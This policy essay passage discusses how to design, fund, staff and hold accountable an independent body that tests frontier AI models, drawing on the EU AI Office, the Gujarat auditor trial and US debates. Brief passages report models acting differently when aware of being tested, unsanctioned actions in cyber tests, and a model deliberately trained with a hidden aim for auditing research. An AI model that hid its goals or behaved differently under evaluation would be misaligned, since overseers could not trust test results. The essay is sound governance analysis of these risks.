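This would guard against another unexplained order like the one in June, but it restricts the agency too much. An agency with classified evidence of a danger could do nothing if the evaluator had missed that danger. The listed remedies also apply mostly after a first dangerous release, although Amodei wrote in an essay the same month that the government should block unsafe models. Letting the agency use its own tests as well would be better, provided that it gives written reasons and the developer can appeal quickly.

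An **emergency stop** needs a separate rule because a court may take too long. One public official, such as the head of the supervising agency, should be able to order it. The private body's chief executive could request a stop at any hour but not impose one. Anthropic suggests that emergency measures could lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them, which seems a good limit. The statute should also specify whether the official can stop internal use or a training run. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic would delay comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished a review, but present law gives a legislator little power to require this.

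### Monitoring after release

Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. That is reasonable for a full report, but an agency that may have to order an emergency stop needs a first warning within a day or two.

Incident reports also depend on the company noticing the incident. After the accidents in its cyber tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Staff discovered the missing set in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organization. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. An AI statute should require developers to keep such records for a fixed period and let the body's staff inspect samples, even when no one has reported a problem.

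### The European arrangement

The European Union has given these powers to a public authority and attached outside experts to it. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for them:

- It can demand documents and information from a developer.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the model's interface or to its source code.
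- It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not require approval before release. The Commission can evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or when it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union.

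A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office and helps it develop tests. The Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel's most useful power is to issue a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a specific risk at European level. The Commission can then open an evaluation but does not have to.

The advisory forum represents interests rather than expertise. Its members come from large companies, start-ups, civil society and universities. The EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies and three European standards organisations have permanent seats. The forum gives opinions but does not vote on models.

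This arrangement avoids several problems of a mixed board. Companies can explain what a rule would cost them without being able to block it, and the experts can issue alerts without deciding how to respond to them. The arrangement also fits the *Meroni* limit on delegation, because officials make every binding decision. Its main weakness is that the Commission both chooses the experts and decides whether to act on their alerts. An American version could require the agency to answer each alert in writing by a deadline.

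### What a test can't certify

A certificate is only as good as the tests behind it. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, worries that the debate about auditing has got ahead of the science. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good benchmark score may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on that benchmark.

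Small samples are another limit. If a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no dangerous behaviour, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

or roughly 3/*n*. If the British institute had seen no unsanctioned actions in its 43 runs, the true rate could still have been almost 7 percent. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs, and a widely used model may perform far more tasks than that in a day.

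Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In its March review, METR thought that a model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed. METR was more confident that the risk was very low because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A review before release can't draw on such evidence, so the first certificate for a new model should carry less weight than a later one.

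More access does not solve these problems. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. The body should avoid calling any model "safe". Its certificate could name the exact version and safeguards, list the tests and their error margins, and expire after a few months or when the developer makes a significant change.

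### Findings that are security secrets

Some results would help an attacker, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards against biological weapons. The body would need to keep these from the public, and perhaps from most of its own board. METR, which holds far less of this material than a national body would, has already attracted attackers. METR (2026) reported that in March someone stole a key that gave paid access to public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

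Government facilities are better protected, but secrecy there can hide mistakes. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider with technical knowledge can catch an error. It proposes that research centres under contract to the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their contracts limit outside work. However, their dependence on the Defense Department could make them reluctant to contradict it.

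An AI body could write three versions of each finding. The public version would include the overall result and a notice that the body had withheld information. A confidential version would include trade secrets and go to the developer and the supervising agency. A third version would include the details of any weapon or attack, and only staff with security clearance could work with it, in a government facility. At least two public members of the board should have clearance, so that officials are not the only people who know why the agency blocked a model.

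The developer would usually need to see enough of the secret version to fix the flaw, but some of its engineers may be foreign nationals who can't obtain clearance. The agency could describe the model's dangerous behaviour to these engineers without revealing the intelligence behind its concern. It should review each secret finding at fixed intervals and publish what no longer needs protection, because a repaired flaw may be safe to describe within months.

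## Paying for the body and staffing it

A body that tests every frontier model within a month needs skilled people, computing power and secure rooms. Its designer needs a source of money that neither a company nor a politician can easily cut off after an unwelcome finding.

### Five sources of money

| Source | Who decides the amount | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The legislature, usually every year | No company can withhold the money | Politicians can |
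| Compulsory levy | The supervising agency, within a statute | No company can opt out | A few large companies pay most of it |
| Voluntary contributions | The contributors | Needs no new law | Contributors can stop |
| Fee for each assessment | The company and its assessor | Each company pays for its own review | The assessor wants the company to hire it again |
| Pooled fund that assigns assessors | The fund's rules | A company can't choose or dismiss its assessor | Someone has to run the fund fairly |

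Tax funding is the most independent of the companies, but American legislators have provided little. In June, NIST (2026), the standards agency in the Commerce Department, put the federal testing centre's budget at $11.0 million. The administration wanted to raise it to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre could benefit from more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported. In June a House committee advanced a bill to authorise the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law.

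Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. The stopgap law that keeps agencies open was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than a 30-day review. If a developer could release its model once the waiting period ended, a shutdown could let it release the model untested. A statute that funds testing through taxes should pause the waiting period during a shutdown or exempt the testers from the shutdown.

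Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has allotted its AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the following four years. The institute can therefore sign long contracts, but its budget will not grow as models become more capable and harder to test.

A compulsory levy avoids the annual vote on funding. The Supreme Court confirmed in a 2024 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that Congress can give an agency a standing source of money. Such a source is still not fully secure. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum that the bureau could draw by almost half.

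### What Meta can withdraw

Meta's Oversight Board has a safer form of voluntary funding than most. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. It can't take that money back, but it can decline to add more. Meta has signalled that it may stop paying after 2028, according to a summary by IMA, an association for independent media, of an account by Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute. If funding did stop, the board could start losing staff well before the money ran out.

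Meta can also change the policies the board works with. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful content. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, but could not reverse them.

AI developers that fund a body voluntarily could promise five years of payments and extend the promise by one year every year, so a company that stopped extending it would still owe four years of payments. They should also promise free access to their models, because running large numbers of tests at commercial prices is expensive. Without that promise, a company could withdraw free access as easily as a donation. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers of the riskiest models are already expected to give external evaluators free access, as Fortune (2026) reported.

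### Fees from the company under assessment

The White House pact relies on fees, since each company will hire its own auditor. Stan points out that the pact sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then wait a long time for a report.

Careful auditors may also lose business to careless ones who charge less. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) makes this argument and calls for rules on who can do the work. Such rules would help established audit firms, but credit-rating agencies did face a similar pressure to please their customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people.

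More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators that are not owned or governed by any frontier company, do no other significant business with those companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

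The rule on payment resembles California's and has the same gap. A flat fee doesn't depend on the finding, but the next contract might.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on closing this gap comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

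Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, received a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
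3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges secretly repeated some of those auditors' readings too.

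| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the colleges placed there | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Several audit firms worked for both groups of plants and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the drop. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but the share of readings truly within the limits barely rose. The reduction in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

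Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant with an assigned auditor. The trial also lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

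Random assignment is one part of the design that would be simple to copy for AI, but with five developers and a handful of assessors, each assessor would be assigned to the same developer again fairly soon. An assessor needs weeks to learn a developer's systems. For markets like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, and two or three years might suit AI.

Repeating the measurements is harder. Two chemists who sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two assessors who run the same benchmark on the same version of a model may still disagree about whether it is deceptive, and no instrument can settle the question. The body could instead give assessors a model with a deliberate flaw and see who finds it. Anthropic researchers tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams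 discovered the aim, and the fourth, which had roughly the access an ordinary customer gets, did not.

Honest reports also changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off power or water to nearly 10 percent of the plants. If nobody can penalise an AI developer, a more honest assessment may have little effect on its behaviour.

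### The evaluation clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal office that would apply part of this approach to AI. The office would accredit auditors against minimum standards, and the government would oversee the audit firms directly. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign each developer an auditor.

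Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have made it harder for federal agencies to be neutral technical judges. They would therefore have the government supervise private auditors. But the president could presumably dismiss the head of the clearinghouse too, and a compliant head could send a friendly auditor to a favoured company. Choosing at random among qualified auditors, by a published method, would make such favouritism harder.

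The proposal's main weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so the developer with the most to hide can stay out. Congress could make joining a condition of government contracts, or compulsory for the largest developers. It could also add repeat checks of auditors' work, as in Gujarat, because an assigned auditor has little reason to please the developer but may still be careless.

A nonprofit could run a similar fund without waiting for Congress. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes this and cites the AI Safety Fund, an industry-backed fund for safety research that the independent Meridian Institute originally managed. Independent management would reduce the antitrust risk when competitors pool their money. The fund would pay only assessors with good internal security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Without legislation, though, the fund would depend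 on donors, as Meta's board does.

The fee also has to match the depth of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited system audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. If a fund paid the same for all four, auditors would have the same reason to skip work as those in Gujarat, where the usual price of an audit was below the cost of taking the measurements.

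### A levy of 0.2 percent

If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.2 percent would raise $200 million. The table divides that revenue among five imaginary companies, and its last column shows what they would pay if the law limited each to a quarter of the total.

| Developer | Revenue | Levy at 0.2% | Levy with a limit of $50 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $45 billion | $90 million | $50 million |
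| B | $30 billion | $60 million | $50 million |
| C | $15 billion | $30 million | $50 million |
| D | $7 billion | $14 million | $35 million |
| E | $3 billion | $6 million | $15 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $200 million | $200 million |

Without a limit, Company A supplies 45 percent of the budget. If it stopped paying while fighting the levy in court, the body would have to dismiss staff or find another $90 million. The limit reduces this dependence, but the smaller companies make up the difference. Raising the same total requires a higher rate of 0.5 percent, which D and E pay in full while A pays only 0.11 percent.

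A reserve seems fairer. If the body saved a tenth of its income, it would have $90 million after four and a half years, enough to replace A's payments for one year. Congress could provide the reserve at the start and let the body repay it.

The definition of revenue matters as much as the rate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had total revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so a 0.2 percent levy on all of it would cost the company over $800 million. If the levy covered only revenue from AI, Google would have to decide how much of its search advertising revenue counted. A research company with no revenue would pay nothing under either definition. It might be better to base the levy on what each company spends on developing frontier models, with a minimum payment. The FRONTIER Act's tiers already depend partly on development spending, so the government would need those figures anyway.

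| Body | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| Federal testing centre, fiscal 2026 | $11 million |
| The same centre, as requested for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £60 million, or roughly $80 million |
| INPO, the nuclear operators' institute | About $110 million |
| Illustrative AI levy | $200 million |
| FINRA, planned expenses for 2026 | $1.22 billion |

The levy would give the body about 18 times the American centre's 2026 budget. If 150 technical employees cost $700,000 each, including overheads, and 100 other employees cost $250,000 each, staffing would total $130 million, leaving $70 million for computing, outside assessors and security. INPO spends less than $300,000 per employee, but it doesn't have to recruit from AI companies or rent the kind of computers they use.

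### Separate money for standards

Nguyen and colleagues propose separate budgets for safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, for testing tools, and for evaluations. No money from AI companies should pay for the specifications. Companies could instead fund testing tools for all evaluators to use, through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks.

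Congress could pay for the standards work from taxes fairly cheaply, since writing standards costs much less than testing models. If 25 of the 150 technical employees wrote standards, they would cost $17.5 million a year, which is less than the administration wanted to spend on the testing centre in 2027.

The separation is most useful when companies contribute voluntarily. It is less important if the industry's money comes from a compulsory levy, because no company can threaten to withhold it. The separation would not stop companies from influencing a standard through seats on the board.

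Money for tools can still affect the standards. If companies paid for good software to test for cyberattacks but not for deception, the body would find it easier to write strict standards for cyberattacks. The body should therefore choose which tools to build, even when companies pay for them.

### Recruiting and borrowing staff

Base salaries for most American civil servants are capped at about $200,000. Experienced researchers at frontier developers can earn several times as much, often largely in shares. A body outside the federal pay system could offer more than the civil service, but it would struggle to match the shares. It would probably find it easiest to recruit academics, researchers who have already made their money, and people who want to work in public service for a few years.

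Special hiring rules would help a government office. A Senate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035 and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside government, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

Secondments, in which an employer lends staff for a fixed period, bring in knowledge of current models. The main federal law on such loans covers universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but not ordinary companies, so a government body would need new authority to borrow a developer's engineers. An engineer who will return to a developer has a reason to protect it and to be hard on its rivals. Borrowed engineers should therefore help design tests but take no part in findings about any company. The body should also pay their salaries, so they are not on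 a developer's payroll while they see confidential plans.

Evaluators who work inside a company can come to sympathise with the people they see every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, has traditionally limited how long each can stay at one site. An AI body could rotate its embedded staff every year or two, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

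Stock ownership is a particular problem in AI because many recruits will hold shares in private companies, and they can't always sell them. Until they can, they should not work on any decision that could affect the shares' value. Federal officials who have to sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax. Employees of a private body don't qualify, and some good candidates might refuse the job unless Congress extends the rule to them.

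### When staff leave for the industry

Studies have found different effects when people leave an overseer to work in the industry. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also lenient towards other likely employers, and the resulting patents were of lower quality. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) that credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of the other companies they rated.

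Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher while at the agency, perhaps because winning cases showed future employers their skill. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks wanted the regulators' expertise and were not simply rewarding leniency.

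The visibility of the work may explain the difference. A lawyer's victories in court are public, so a tough record is a good advertisement. An outsider would find it much harder to notice that an examiner was too generous with one patent. Much AI testing is closer to the examiner's work, because testers make technical judgements about confidential material.

A waiting period before testers can join a company they have reviewed would reduce the temptation, but it is a heavy burden in a field that changes fast. The body could pay testers while they wait and let them teach or do public research. If 15 testers left each year on salaries of $400,000, paying them for a full year would cost $6 million, or 3 percent of the illustrative budget. The rule could cover only those who worked on that company's reviews, so that it doesn't discourage everyone else from applying.

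The waiting period should be in the statute. California, where many of these people live, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from taking a new job, so a private body there could not rely on a clause in its employment contracts.

The body should also check the past work of anyone who leaves for a developer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires credit-rating agencies to do this when an analyst joins a company whose securities the analyst helped to rate. An AI body could have a second team re-examine a departing tester's findings about the new employer from the previous year and rerun the most important tests.

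## Holding the body itself to account

Secure funding and good staff make mistakes rarer, but someone still has to answer for the rest. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens says an official or organisation is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official or organisation may face consequences. This definition is narrower and easier to check than the common use of "accountability" to mean openness or good conduct.

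Publishing a test report does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Nor does reserving board seats for the public, because those members speak before a decision and accountability comes afterwards. The consequences can be mild, though, or come from someone other than the examiner. For example, a legislature can punish a failure it reads about in an audit, even though the auditor usually can't.

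### Who answers to whom

| Participant | Who can demand an explanation | Possible consequences | Likely excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected official who appoints members | Voters and the press | Losing an election | The experts approved it |
| Head of the supervising agency | President, Congress, courts | Dismissal, a smaller budget, a reversed decision | The body recommended it |
| Public member | The agency | Removal from the board | The agency made the final decision |
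| Industry member | The agency, and their employer | Removal, or trouble at work | The public members had a majority |
| Tester | The body's chief executive | Dismissal | The board chose the test |
| Developer | The agency, courts, customers | Fines, damages, a blocked release | The government cleared the model |

The industry member has the extra difficulty of answering to both the agency, which wants that member to judge standards fairly, and an employer, which may want lenient ones. Bovens calls this the problem of "many eyes".

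Everyone in the table answers to somebody, but there may still be no one who can be held responsible for a bad decision. Bovens calls this the problem of "many hands". It is worse in a mixed body than in a ministry, where the minister answers to parliament for everyone below. The head of the agency in a mixed body doesn't work for the board and has no authority over its members from outside government.

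According to Bovens, a forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or every member equally, or each person according to what they did. A statute could use different approaches for different tasks. The agency head should answer for every decision to allow or block a release, whatever the board advised. The board is small enough to answer collectively for its standards, as a cabinet does, provided members who voted against a standard can say so publicly. A tester should answer personally for hiding a result, but not for following a poor standard.

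### When a cleared model causes harm

Suppose a private body tests a new model and finds that one copy can't carry out a serious cyberattack. A tester notes that several copies working together might manage it, but the board's standard covers only single copies. The board votes six to three to recommend release, and the supervising agency agrees. Four months later, criminals use 40 copies to shut down hospital networks, and patients die.

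A standard could realistically have such a gap. De Mooy (2026) warns in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that current rules apply to individual models, while more of the risk now comes from groups of AI agents that share tools and memory.

**Congress** can summon the agency head, the board's chair and the developer's chief executive, and demand their documents. It can then change the law or the agency's budget. But it would hear classified findings behind closed doors, so voters might never learn why the agency let the model through.

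The **supervising agency** can demand the body's files, remove its directors for cause or withdraw its recognition. But the agency approved the standard and made the final decision, so it has a reason to blame the body. Congress addressed a similar conflict in aviation in 1974 by making the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, fully independent of the department that contains the FAA. A separate investigator for serious AI incidents would help in the same way, although it would compete with the body for scarce experts.

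In the **courts**, the families could sue the developer, the body or the government, and each claim would meet a different obstacle.

A developer sued over a cleared model would argue that the clearance shows it took care, and might argue that the clearance bars the lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter prevented a patient from suing under state law over its design. The Court relied on a clause in the medical device law, so an AI statute should specify that clearing a model does not bar such claims.

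The private body would probably claim immunity. Federal appeals courts have protected self-regulatory organisations in finance from damages for their regulatory work, even when they do it badly. In 2007 one court let an investor sue the NASD over advertisements promoting the company WorldCom, because advertising is not regulation. Testing an AI model would plainly count as regulation.

The families could sue the government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), this exception barred claims over the FAA's choice to check only parts of an aircraft design. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court let a family sue after a baby caught polio from a vaccine, because they alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving test data the rules required. The families in the AI case would therefore have a much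 stronger case if the agency had skipped a compulsory step than if it had judged the risk badly.

The families would also need evidence. The law that created the PCAOB, the audit regulator, keeps its inspection records out of civil lawsuits. A similar rule for AI would encourage developers to cooperate with testers, but it would also prevent the families from getting the tester's note from the body.

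Under the White House's review framework, the public might know even less and might not even learn that the government had reviewed a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the final copy of the framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly. The European Union at least requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

The law should protect judgements the body makes in good faith, because testers who could lose a lawsuit over any wrong judgement would clear very little. But the law should let people sue the body if it skipped a required test or concealed a result.

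### Reasons, dissents and records

The agency and the board should publish their reasons soon after each decision. Members who disagree should be able to publish a dissent, as *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) suggests for standards organisations. In the hospital case, the three members who voted no could have warned everyone about groups of agents four months before the attack.

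An overseer can also weaken itself by not explaining its decisions. Cohen and Suzor recall that OpenAI's nonprofit board gave no specific and persuasive reasons when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The dismissal looked arbitrary, and pressure from investors and staff soon brought him back. But if the body publishes dissents, a developer can quote them in a lawsuit, and members may write for an audience when they should be seeking agreement.

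Open-records law lets people ask for documents that officials did not choose to publish. The federal law generally doesn't cover private bodies, so Congress would have to extend it. Answering requests takes staff time, and developers may put less in writing if they expect strangers to read it. Requests may also produce very little, as happened with the White House framework.

### The framework nobody could read

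By 1 August officials had finished the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the final version with a group that also included Meta and Nvidia, but the White House decided not to publish it.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations. Companies that haven't read the framework can't plan their releases around it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, told Trump in September that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable capture and entrench those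 companies' models.

The framework reportedly covers only closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes two views of leaving out open models. The exclusion could help companies that are trying to catch up, because they avoid a review, or hurt them if customers prefer "government-approved" models. That harm would be commercial, since Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text disclaims any restriction on open models after release. The fear of harm to open developers is reasonable, but the harm has not yet been measured.

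Security is a good reason to keep parts of the system secret. Published tests would help developers train their models to pass, and could show a hostile government which abilities American agencies look for. The coalition accepted that officials might withhold some portions. But the executive order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold for coverage, not the framework itself. A White House official said only that the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified.

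The government can publish what triggers a review while keeping its methods of assessment secret. De Mooy notes that it has done this for decades with export controls, publishing the encryption strengths and chip speeds that trigger them. It could likewise publish the threshold of computing power and the kinds of dangerous ability that trigger an AI review. Officials would also need a power like the one Thomas proposes, to call in companies that stay just below the computing threshold.

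Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit, sued four agencies on 1 September to obtain the framework, complaining that they were applying it under "unknown legal authorities". The government soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly everything of interest had been redacted and that the pages revealed almost nothing except the names of two officials involved. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. A statute should therefore list what the agency must publish without waiting for a request.

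### Appeals in both directions

De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named legal power. The developer would receive written reasons, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. Customers need notice too. When Anthropic's models went offline for 19 days in June, the companies that depended on them had no warning.

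Like OpenAI's June framework, her plan would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline. That gives officials a strong reason to finish on time. But if the testers are short of staff, the agency head should be able to extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, by signing a public explanation.

Appeals by companies create a bias toward clearing models, because a developer will challenge a block but nobody has a similar reason to challenge a clearance. Over time, officials may learn that clearing a model causes them less trouble. People whom a model might harm should therefore be able to request a new review and receive a written answer. They will often struggle to go to court themselves. Cohen and Suzor point out that some courts require a concrete injury, which rules out lawsuits to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet.

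Petitions cause delay, and rivals might fund them to hold up a competitor. The law could limit petitions to groups that meet published criteria and disclose their donors, and it could let the model stay on sale during the review unless the agency finds an urgent danger.

### Auditors, hearings and whistleblowers

Congress should have its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) check, as outside auditors, whether the body follows its own rules. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, are less protected from dismissal, and President Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025. The GAO auditors should be able to inspect the private body's files as well as the agency's. They would need technical staff and security clearances, and each additional person with access makes a leak a little more likely.

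Hearings let legislators question officials in public, but they reward legislators for performing and witnesses for blaming someone absent. Congress could reduce this blame-shifting by requiring the agency head and the board's chair to testify together every year. Preparing for hearings takes time away from testing, so one joint hearing is better than separate ones before six committees.

Auditors and legislators can miss what employees see every day. A whistleblower first brought wide press coverage to robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automation to claim welfare debts that many people did not owe. Cohen and Suzor recount how complaints, class actions, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission established what had gone wrong.

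The main federal whistleblower law protects civil servants, so an AI statute would have to cover the private body's employees and people on loan to it. It should also name someone with clearance who can receive classified complaints. Financial awards would encourage more reports. The SEC, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. But some reports will be false or malicious, and an innocent tester could spend months under investigation.

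### Expiry dates and dissolution

An expiry date forces the legislature to decide whether the body should continue. De Mooy also suggests a trigger that would return the question to Congress if the reviewers keep failing to report.

Automatic expiry has risks, as an example from Texas shows. State agencies there expire unless the legislature renews them, usually after 12 years. In 2017 a fight over which toilets transgender people could use held up a routine bill to preserve the state's medical board, and the governor had to call a special session. If AI oversight expired in the same way, developers could lobby Congress to do nothing until it lapsed. Only the private body's recognition should therefore expire. If it does, developers should still have to submit their models, and the supervising agency should take over the tests.

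The agency also needs a way to dissolve a failing body before its expiry date. The Education Department's experience with a college accreditor, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, suggests this can be slow. The accreditor had approved for-profit colleges that later collapsed. The department withdrew its recognition in 2016, but a court found that officials had overlooked evidence, and the next administration restored it. The department withdrew recognition again in 2022, and colleges then had 18 months to find another accreditor.

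An AI agency couldn't leave developers without a reviewer for that long. It should keep copies of the body's tests and records, and have the right to hire the body's staff. This preparation costs money and may never be needed, but without it the threat to dissolve the body isn't credible.

### The democratic objection

Austin objects to decisions being made in private meetings, and cites polls in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The White House has let the companies meet to set standards, but could still prosecute them under competition law if it dislikes the result. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating several of the companies. He also sits on the task force that manages the government's relationship with them, so a company can't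 easily tell which role he is speaking in.

The polls are good evidence that people want more oversight, but they don't settle what a standard should contain. Cohen and Suzor add that a majority can overlook a harm that falls mainly on a small group. They argue that people must be able to challenge decisions afterwards, which requires the means to organise, power divided among several institutions, and information that doesn't come only from the companies. They are sceptical of public consultations run by AI companies, because the companies choose the questions and can ignore the answers.

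Cohen and Suzor's argument supports appeals and independent audits more than extra public seats on the board. They accept that the right amount of challenge varies, so their argument doesn't require every decision to be open to everyone. An advocacy group has a strong claim to contest how much risk the public must accept, but a weaker one to contest the wording of a secret biology test.

### A citizens' assembly

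In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, Hélène Landemore calls for a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of AI development. Members of such assemblies are usually ordinary people chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and then make recommendations. This one would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

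Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game where everyone does best by cooperating but each player needs to trust the others. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which beats racing only if *p* is above 75 percent. Evaluators could raise that confidence by checking what each lab does, but a rival government won't trust evaluators who are brought in by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness that all sides find credible.

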